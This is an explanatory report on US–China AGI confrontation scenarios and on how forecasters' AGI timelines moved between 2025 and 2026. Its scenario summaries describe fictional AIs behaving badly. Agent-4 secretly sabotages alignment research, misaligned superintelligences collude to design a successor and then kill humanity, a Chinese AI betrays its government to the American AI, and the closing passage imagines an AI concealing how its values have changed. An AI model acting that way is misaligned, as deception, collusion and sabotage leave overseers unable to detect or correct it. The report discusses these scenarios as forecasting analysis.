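# How US–China AGI confrontation stories change if AGI arrives in the 2030s or later

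## What do the US–China AGI confrontation stories say, and why do they end before 2030?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Since 2024, several forecasters and one leading AI company have described, sometimes month by month, how the United States and China might compete to build it, and how that competition might end in war, in a treaty, or with one country powerless against the other. In the best-known accounts, the crisis comes between 2027 and 2029.

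A few other terms recur in all of them. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in datacentres, that companies use to train and run AI models. Export controls are the US and allied rules, in force since 2022, that restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A country's lead is how many months its best AI is ahead of the other country's.

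A timeline is a forecast of when some AI milestone will arrive, usually stated as a median or most likely year. Takeoff is the period from AI that automates coding or AI research to superintelligence. Either can be long while the other is short. For example, AI might take over AI research in 2028 and need ten years to become superintelligent, or take it over in 2038 and become superintelligent ten months later.

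### The plot of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the most detailed of these stories. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. According to the AI Futures Project's online edition, the preparation included about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* presents its story as a forecast and cautions that it makes no recommendations.

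The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, obtained by smuggling banned Taiwanese chips, buying older ones and making its own, which are about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent trails OpenBrain by six months. China's leader, who had been more interested in factories than in software, now commits fully to AI. He orders the country's AI companies to share what they know, and the state begins gathering researchers and chips at a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. More than 80% of new chips go there. Some Party members already talk about blockading or invading Taiwan.

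Chinese intelligence, meanwhile, can probably steal OpenBrain's weights only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. The leadership therefore has to choose which model to steal. It waits for Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, and steals it in February 2027. The thieves use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers, copy roughly 4% of the weights from each, and finish the active part of the operation in under two hours. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little serious damage because 40% of China's AI compute is now at the new site, cut off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

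The theft narrows the gap without closing it, because OpenBrain's models are by then doing much of its AI research. AI 2027 tracks this with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 4 means one week yields as much algorithmic progress as four weeks of unaided human research. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 4 in March 2027, when its AI can do the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply. It rises to 10 in June and 25 in August, when DeepCent's multiplier is 10 and DeepCent is two months behind.

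Also in August, the White House becomes alarmed. It tightens chip restrictions and has OpenBrain's staff wiretapped, which catches the last Chinese spy. Officials draw up a plan to seize the datacentres of OpenBrain's American rivals, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. They also ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacentres. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, with little support from their superiors. In Beijing, hawks want to move against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC supplies more than 80% of American AI chips, and Chinese overtures about a treaty produce no agreement.

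Then researchers at OpenBrain, the American project, find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and that it is secretly sabotaging research that might reveal this. A whistleblower leaks a memo about these findings in October 2027. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using the system, and the main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story splits at this point.

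In the race ending, the committee carries on. China falls three months behind by November, and its leader, who fears both American superintelligence and his own country's AI, offers large concessions in return for a pause. The President refuses on the grounds that America is winning. Both countries spend 2028 building robots and weapons at the urging of their AIs. In 2029 they sign a peace deal to replace the American and Chinese AIs with a single jointly designed one. The two superintelligences, both misaligned, proposed the deal, and the new AI serves only them. It kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

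In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess, and OpenBrain soon shuts Agent-4 down. The replacement is safer but much slower, with a multiplier of 20 against Agent-4's 70, so the American lead is gone by December 2027. By then the President has merged the leading US projects, which gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's compute. China considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown, and diplomats debate several kinds of agreement but settle on none. The extra compute slowly restores a small American lead. In July 2028 the Chinese system, which is misaligned and has no loyalty to China, secretly agrees to betray China to the American system in return for a share of the resources of outer space. The public treaty that follows is a decoy. Around 2030 an AI-assisted coup removes the Chinese government.

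The epilogues of *AI 2027* run to 2030 and beyond, but the contest between the two countries is over by 2028 or 2029. In both versions, AIs write the treaty, and human negotiators never reach an agreement while humans still control the outcome. This is partly a result of the schedule. Co-author Eli Lifland recalls in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on fixing the misalignment within two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that made a longer halt believable.

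### Two companion stories

*AI 2027* had a predecessor in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team. It forecast AGI as soon as 2027, though Lawfare gives his definition as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above human level, a lower bar than matching top experts at nearly everything. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a reader's digest, puts superintelligence about a year after AGI. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner wrote that whoever reaches superintelligence first gains a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China was still a serious competitor.

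Aschenbrenner's timeline was even shorter than the one in *AI 2027*. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, quotes his warning that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a window that closed in June 2026. He expected the US government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, according to the chapter summaries that Bmann Consulting reproduces. Lawfare notes that he was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

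The most recent of the three accounts is *2028* (2026), published in May by Anthropic, which is itself in the race as the developer of the Claude models. It sketches two worlds in 2028, by which time Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the first, the United States has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and capabilities that US labs release in 2028 reach China only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open, Chinese models are a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and military. Neither world involves a stolen superweapon or countries on the brink of war. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it sees no finish line after which one country has conclusively won.

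That objection is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which describes 2026 as the likely breakaway year for American AI and a 12–24 month lead as something policymakers can lock in if they act now. One year's policy would not normally decide an open-ended contest. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the Chinese labs whose access to chips it wants to cut. The paper is still useful for comparison. It estimates that in spring 2026 the best American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, which is close to the six-month lead in *AI 2027*'s scenario for the same period.

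### Why a country with a fifth of the chips is only months behind

Many readers of *AI 2027* thought it underrated China. *Why America Wins*, a reply by the same authors, is almost entirely about compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that, as of 2024, the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15% and everyone else 10%. The essay predicts that those shares will stay about the same through 2027, even with continued smuggling and more Chinese production. Export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese firms, which were reportedly spending about a quarter as much on chips as American firms in 2025. Together, these figures imply that China was adding compute at somewhat under a sixth of the American rate, close to the existing American lead of five to one.

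A fivefold advantage sounds as though it should produce a lead of years. The reason it does not is that no American company owns America's chips. Google, probably the richest in compute, had about 15% of the world total, OpenAI 5–10%, and DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, barely 1%. The authors then have China pool its resources, so that 10 of its 15 percentage points go to one national project, while American compute stays scattered and the leading US firm has 15–20%. The ratio that matters for the race is therefore between 1.5 and 2 to one, and from this the authors forecast that China will lag by three to six months through 2028. They offer no formula for turning a ratio of chips into a number of months, so the lag is best read as an informed judgement. (The scenario itself goes a little lower, to two months, after the theft.)

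They describe the assumptions as generous to China: the controls are enforced sloppily, China centralises almost completely by 2027, and the US hardly centralises at all. If any of these assumptions were less generous, the American lead would grow.

But if China held 25% of the world's chips instead of 15%, and again pooled two thirds of them, its national project would have almost 17% of world compute, level with the leading American firm. That shift of ten percentage points would erase the American lead unless the US government forced its own companies to merge, as it does in the slowdown ending. A shift that large looks unlikely over two or three years but is a much more open question over ten.

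The essay covers talent and energy more briefly. Chinese universities graduate twice as many science and engineering PhDs as American ones, and the essay grants for the sake of argument that China might end up with two to four times as much research talent. But it argues that research ideas constantly leak between companies and countries, and that researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its takeoff model, a talent pool 1,000 times larger, in which every worker matches the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold. The essay therefore argues that two to four times as much talent would make very little difference.

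This last step is weaker than it looks. If a single power law fit those two numbers, doubling the talent would speed up algorithmic research by about 40% and quadrupling it by about 90%, or somewhat less after accounting for the AI workers' higher quality. These gains are small compared with a factor of 25, but not compared with a compute lead of 1.5 or 2 to one. The conclusion holds if AIs take over the research soon, because the number of human researchers then stops mattering. If humans go on doing most of it for another decade, the size of the talent pool has much longer to affect the outcome.

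The authors say their argument about energy depends on their timelines. China has an advantage in power supply, but chips will still be the scarcer input in 2027–28. They say the same dependence applies to chip factories. China cannot make enough advanced chips of its own to matter by 2027, but they agree that it "will be in a strong position" if the explosion in AI capabilities does not come until the 2030s. If enforcement is lax, they expect the American lead to shrink to near zero by 2030.

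### Why 2027?

*AI 2027* has AGI arriving in the year its authors considered single most likely at the time of publication, according to a note the AI Futures Project added in November 2025. Their medians were somewhat later, so the paper did not claim that AGI would probably arrive by 2027. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, the first milestone in the takeoff, was 2030. The authors have since revised their dates more than once.

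The schedule also partly reflects when the scenario was drafted. Lifland told AXRP that work began in early 2024, when the schedule roughly matched Kokotajlo's median. His median had moved later by the time the scenario came out, but shifting the events to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team mostly left the schedule alone. The team also had better evidence for the period up to the end of 2026, where it was largely extending existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores, than for later years, where it was guessing how AI would speed up its own development.

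The stories also end early because their takeoffs are short. *AI 2027* goes from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December, only nine months later. It calls the pace of that year roughly a median guess and says progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At five times slower, the events of 2027 would last until the end of 2031, so the story could run into the 2030s even if it started on the same date.

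Speed also explains why such small gaps matter so much. At the multiplier of 50 that OpenBrain reaches in September 2027, two months produce about eight years of algorithmic progress at the human pace, if the methods can still improve that much. Defence officials in the story wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. The AI Futures Project summary expresses a similar view, that the race ends in war, a deal or "effective surrender" because the leading country will by default build up a decisive advantage.

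In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list four beliefs behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives whoever controls it the means to dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that the rival is racing too. They dispute the second and fourth. If AGI does not confer domination, they argue, the losers may catch up in time, which makes losing far less frightening. A later arrival date directly removes the first belief, and they expect many people to care less about AGI if it is a long way off.

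### The assumptions that depend on the early date

- The world's AI chips stay divided much as they were in 2024, with the United States holding about five times as many as China.
- China's own factories for advanced chips come too late to affect the outcome.
- Because China still depends on foreign chips and equipment, Washington can widen the gap by tightening export controls in the middle of the crisis.
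- The takeoff lasts about a year, so a lead of a few months can decide who dominates.
- China's leadership sees AGI the way American forecasters do, and commits to the race in 2026.
- Governments have only months to react. In *AI 2027* the Pentagon starts planning strikes on datacentres in August 2027, and superintelligence arrives in December.
- The same few months are all that diplomats get to design a treaty, find ways of checking compliance and persuade two governments that distrust each other to sign it.

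## How have the authors' own forecasts moved since 2025?

Between April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo delayed his median forecast for AGI by about two and a half years, and his co-author Eli Lifland delayed his by about three and a half. Both then moved their dates earlier again. By November 2026, they and their colleagues expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, the year given in their scenario. They now consider a 2030s arrival the less likely case, though other forecasters still favour it.

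### The most likely year and the median

A forecast of AGI spreads probability over many years and can be summarised by its mode or its median. The mode, or modal year, is the single year with the highest probability. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. The two usually differ because AGI can come only a little earlier than expected but might come decades later. In a reply to a reader, an author at the AI Futures Project said one reason for this long tail is that the supply of computing power and human labour grows more slowly in later years, which spreads the probability over more years.

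Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, the year the cumulative probability passes 50%. She could honestly set a story in 2027 while putting the odds that AGI will arrive after 2027 at more than three to one.

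The way Kokotajlo's team wrote the scenario probably also pushed its dates earlier. According to the AI Futures Project, they wrote it one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. The natural choice at each step is the most likely next event, which is rarely a serious delay. But if there were ten steps with a 15% chance of a serious delay at each, the chance of at least one would be about 80%. Lifland acknowledged to AXRP that vaguer stories are more likely to be true, but said that specific ones are worth working through even if each is unlikely.

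### Later dates, up to January 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives both men's median forecasts for AGI, which the project calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). It also gives reasons for most of the changes.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | – |
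| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

So on the day *AI 2027* came out, one of its main writers already thought AGI more likely to arrive after 2030 than before.

Kokotajlo had kept his forecast at 2027 since late 2022. He abandoned it in February 2025, mainly because of an argument called "benchmarks and gaps" that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing. They first estimated when AI would reach top scores on a test of research engineering, then added time for everything that separates the test from real work. Kokotajlo thought that disappointing returns from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had probably made him receptive to the argument. He changed his forecast again in August after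 talking to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. By November, his reason for revising his forecast was simply that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

Lifland's reasons had more to do with models. In April 2025 the team had two versions of a timelines model, which gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as an AI that does the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as its company's best engineer. Lifland set his own median at 2030 because he suspected that the models left something out, and he added a year for AGI, making it 2031. In July he moved to 2033, partly to correct errors in the models and partly because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November he moved to 2035 because of the first results from a replacement model, the AI Futures Model.

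These changes are small compared with the two men's earlier shifts. The project reconstructs Kokotajlo's median forecast as roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and about 2050 in July 2022.

The press made the change look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project corrected stories in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*, among others. Some implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old modal year with a new median, or with the date the model gives when every input is set to its median value. That date can be quite different from the median of many simulated runs. Several also attributed the default dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, when they were based on Lifland's inputs at the time.

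Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of the *Guardian* story, told readers that autonomous coding was now expected in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. A reader would take that for a delay of four years or more, but Kokotajlo's median AGI forecast had moved by two and a half years.

Kokotajlo's new median of "around 2030" leaves a good deal of probability that AGI arrives before Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's change of mind therefore does not by itself support the conclusion Marcus drew in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* in November 2025, that AGI was not coming in Trump's term and that US policy needed rethinking. Marcus also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled.

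### Why the dates came forward again in 2026

From January 2026, the team's updates focus on the automated coder, a milestone that comes some time before AGI and is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder. An AI meets this milestone if a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The AI Futures Model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need, then simulates when a company will have that much. Effective compute is training compute, scaled up to account for better algorithms. The first version based its estimate on the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long the tasks it can complete take a human. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) estimated that this horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months.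 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder's arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

By the next update, in August, the team was unhappy with the method. Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about how sharply the trend will accelerate, which leads to vastly different dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways of estimating the requirement. One extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. The other extrapolates revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points that AI gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores.

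The medians moved only slightly, to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. Brendan Halstead gave his own forecast for the first time, January 2029. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but this agreement is weaker support than it sounds because he guessed the inputs to all three himself. He and his colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

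They also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of that pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo moved his median earlier by a month because of this comparison.

The estimate averages very different measures. A critic at the blog Second Thoughts objected to an earlier version, which put the pace at 65%. By the team's own scoring, AI was giving software researchers only 17% of the uplift predicted for that point, while benchmark scores and datacentre construction were raising the average. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. The team also now thinks it overestimated how much AI was helping when the scenario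 began, which partly explains the low uplift score. Other predictions failed outright, including that China's AI projects would merge by mid-2026.

### How long until the automated coder?

The August update includes a version of the uplift method that uses only three numbers, so anyone can check it. Uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The method assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed from AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives.

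The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25 doublings, and at 5 months each they take a little over 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. (Kokotajlo's own median is six months earlier, largely because in the full model growth speeds up as AI automates more of the work.)

Mid-August 2026 to January 2030 is about 40.5 months. Spreading 4.25 doublings over that period gives a doubling time of 9.5 months, so the extra speed would have to double about half as fast as Kokotajlo thinks for the date to slip into the 2030s. For it to slip to 2035, the doubling time would have to be about two years.

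The answer depends just as much on how much AI helps programmers today, and the evidence on that is poor. A METR study published in February 2026 measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. The table repeats the calculation for each starting point, keeping the target at 20.

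| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Arrival if each takes 5 months | Doubling time that delays arrival to January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 2.7 | September 2027 | 15 months |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 4.25 | May 2028 | 9.5 months |
| 1.2 (METR, upper figure) | 6.6 | May 2029 | 6.2 months |
| 1.04 (METR, lower figure) | 8.9 | spring 2030 | 4.6 months |

Disagreement about the present is therefore enough to move the date by two and a half years, even if everyone agrees about the future. The target uplift matters much less. Replacing 20 with 32, the full model's figure at the automated coder milestone, adds less than four months.

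The doubling time also comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling roughly every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because the second survey followed an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. They grant that the employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but point out that a steady exaggeration wouldn't change the growth rate. This holds unless the exaggeration has also been growing. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought the trend was slower.

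### The METR report of November 2026

The forecasts moved much further three months after the August update. On 5 November, four METR researchers published a report after spending 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's AI development, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

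Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI's contribution to the speed-up was 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. This is a much bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

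All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as moving his median from about 2030 to 2027 in a single update. The forecasters' probabilities that AGI itself will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

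They estimated these dates in several ways. A straight-line projection of AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated point to late 2027, and its employees' reports of how much faster they work point to mid-2028. They also took the existing AI Futures Model and kept only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those runs is February 2027.

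This last method probably overstates the case. It treats 1.7 as certain, though METR's own range is wide, and it keeps only runs to which the model gave a very low probability three months earlier. When a noisy measurement conflicts with a prior estimate, the truth usually lies somewhere between them. The model may also just be wrong, since it gave the observed result less than a 4% chance, and in that case its earlier dates deserve little weight. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in the model but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. The other methods aren't independent checks, since most of them use data from the same company.

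Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's evidence that AI R&D is accelerating. Anthropic redacted the most important parts, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said were proprietary and could have helped competitors. Mother Jones also notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. TheZvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which would show whether the acceleration can continue. He adds that the publicly released models alone are also consistent with one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on including Anthropic's unreleased models.

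TheZvi, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, finds METR's result unsurprising because AI companies had been describing the same thing for months. But he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from other companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and that real work is messier. His data and METR's don't flatly contradict each other,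 because METR measured test scores at one company and Naam looks at everyday work at two others. AI could be improving quickly on tests while remaining mediocre at everyday work. The forecasters would have to settle which of the two matters more for automating AI research, and Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

Marcus announced the postponement in November 2025. Almost exactly a year later, on 19 November, Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on the military news site *Defense One*, that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as early as the following year.

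### How much probability is left for the 2030s?

Before the METR report, these forecasters left a good deal. The August forecasts for the automated coder look like this:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

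Halstead thought the model was too confident. He lowered the chance it gave him of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. That leaves a 40% chance of 2030 or later and a 20% chance of 2035 or later. Lifland gave a 50% chance of 2030 or later. Since AGI comes after the automated coder, the chance of AGI arriving in the 2030s or later was higher still.

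Those shares are smaller in the November forecasts, but not zero. A 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028 leaves a 35–65% chance of 2028 or later, and some of that must fall after 2030. People outside the group put more probability on those later years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation, which is probably a higher bar than AGI, is 2040.

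Larger panels also gave later dates, though none of the panels below had seen the METR report. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. If it does, the median arrival year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). The experts' figures therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of 80%. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

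In late July 2026, about 1,900 people on the forecasting site Metaculus put the "first general AI system" in October 2032. That question requires a robot that can assemble a model car, while definitions of AGI based on cognitive tasks do not. A separate question on "weakly general AI", which requires little more than passing a few tests and learning a video game, stood at August 2028. The two dates are four years apart, which is more than Kokotajlo's forecast slipped in 2025, so a forecast date means little without its definition of AGI.

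Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took between six and 18. This record is a good reason to give less weight to the panels' medians of 2047 or 2050. It is weaker evidence on whether some later obstacle will delay the last stages, because it covers only 18 months.

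In August Lifland and colleagues said that the AI Futures Project's dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. They admitted that their earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, because their documents implied an allowance for such slowdowns while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. The dates may therefore have moved between January and August partly because the question changed. The November forecasts again assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown, starting with an industry-wide pause and followed by an international agreement like the one in their 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*.

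So AGI is more likely to arrive in the 2030s than any of these forecasts implies, and the gap grows with the chance of a deliberate slowdown. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, AGI would probably arrive that late only if governments or companies delayed it, while under Erdil's it could easily arrive then without any deliberate delay.

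## What happens in a confrontation story set in the 2030s?

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has also written a story in which AGI arrives after 2030 even though no government tries to delay it. He posted *A 2032 Takeoff Story* on LessWrong in November 2025, under the name romeo, when his colleagues' median forecasts for AGI were close to the latest dates they have given. *AI 2027* describes him as a Harvard computer science student and former AI policy fellow.

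The story splits into two branches after AI takes over coding around the turn of 2033. In the fast branch, an American company reaches superintelligence within months and loses control of it. In the slow branch, China overtakes the United States, the two countries sabotage each other for about a year, and the United States surrenders in late 2035.

Dean wrote the story on three Sundays. He warns that he did little research and that the endings are weak, but he calls it a very central version of the future he expects.

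### 2026 to 2032: products, chips and robots

For the first six years, AI companies concentrate on selling products. More users bring in more money and supply feedback that the companies need to train the next version. Dean calls the result a deployment race. The top four American companies together earn nearly $100 billion a year from AI in mid-2026 and $1 trillion in late 2028. Revenue across the industry passes $10 trillion in late 2032. By then American unemployment is 10%, and AI is the main issue in a presidential election that J. D. Vance wins.

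AI research speeds up much less than sales do. In early 2030, on tests that resemble real programming, the best AIs complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, and AI makes research at the leading companies 40% faster. Dean attributes this to the difficulty of finding good training feedback for long, complicated tasks. This part of the story already looks too slow. If the November 2026 estimate of a 1.7-times speed-up at Anthropic is right, Anthropic passed Dean's 2030 figure about three years early.

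China's part of the story is mostly about chips. In 2025 the government pushes Chinese AI companies to use domestic chips, and after a year of bugs the companies see how far behind those chips are. By late 2026 the government has tripled its spending on the chip industry to $120 billion a year, about 3% of the national budget. The hardest problem is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The older method uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and the newer one uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines.

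Chinese engineers take apart ASML's DUV machines, Chinese firms hire former ASML employees, and state hackers break into ASML's networks. In late 2027 China begins mass production with its own DUV machines, which can make chips like those the United States had in 2020. It reaches mass production with its own EUV machines in early 2031.

Dean describes China as moving through the stages of lithography at twice ASML's historical speed, and later at four times. The dates in his story imply slower progress. He puts China 15 years behind ASML in 2023, 13 years behind in late 2027 and eight years behind in early 2031, which works out to about one and a half times ASML's speed in the first period and two and a half times in the second.

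His argument from spending is also weaker than it looks. ASML spent about $30 billion on research and development between 2000 and 2024. In Dean's story, two Chinese programmes each spend over $10 billion a year, so together they would match ASML's total in 18 months. But ASML also used about 300,000 employee-years, which China would need 15 years to match with about 10,000 people in each programme. Dean became less confident after talking to experts, and now sees roughly a 30% chance of China meeting the story's lithography dates.

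The United States has more capital and more chips, but it can't build power stations fast enough. China controls much of the solar supply chain, and gas turbine makers need two or three years to expand. In 2028 American AI companies therefore build more computing capacity abroad than at home. Chinese spies get into the datacentres abroad far more often than the ones in the United States.

Robots become China's other big advantage. Between 2024 and early 2032, each country spends about $400 billion on them. A Chinese robot costs around $2,000 and an American one $10,000, so China has 200 million and the United States 40 million. Chinese factories are making another 100 million a year. About 10% of the robots in each country work in homes, and most of the others work in factories or on building sites. Dean has since changed his estimate of the gap from five times to between four and ten times.

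### The fast branch: an American company loses control

In January 2033 the leading American company automates all of its coding. It has computing power equal to 400 million Nvidia H100 chips, and had been using only a twentieth of this for its own research. It now gives a quarter to its new model, SuperCoder-1, which is as good as the company's median researcher at choosing experiments. A month later, an improved version is as good as the best humans, and the company no longer needs people to do AI research.

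Chinese spies can pass on the algorithms and the code, but China can't quickly repeat a training run that took more than six months and used huge amounts of data from the company's users. It also can't quickly steal the weights until the company deploys the model in its poorly secured datacentres around the world. After that, China plays no further part in this branch.

The company's researchers know that its models are misaligned, but they keep using them for research under tight control. This research produces algorithms that need about a thousandth as much data. The US government has little idea what is happening. The company spends two months working out how to make the next model love humans, then starts training it in July because it fears that rivals have the same algorithms. Within days the model outperforms top human experts, and by the end of the summer it is superintelligent.

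The training partly works. The AI is fond of people the way a child is fond of toys, and it gives them wonderful technology, including technology that makes death avoidable. But it gets bored, expands into space to pursue its other goals, and about a century later destroys the solar system for its energy.

Kokotajlo wasn't convinced by this ending, because Dean doesn't explain why an AI's life should resemble a human childhood. He suggested that an AI that learns as efficiently as a person might have goals as changeable as a person's. It could gain a century of experience in less than a year and end up with very different values. At some point it would foresee this change and decide not to tell anyone.

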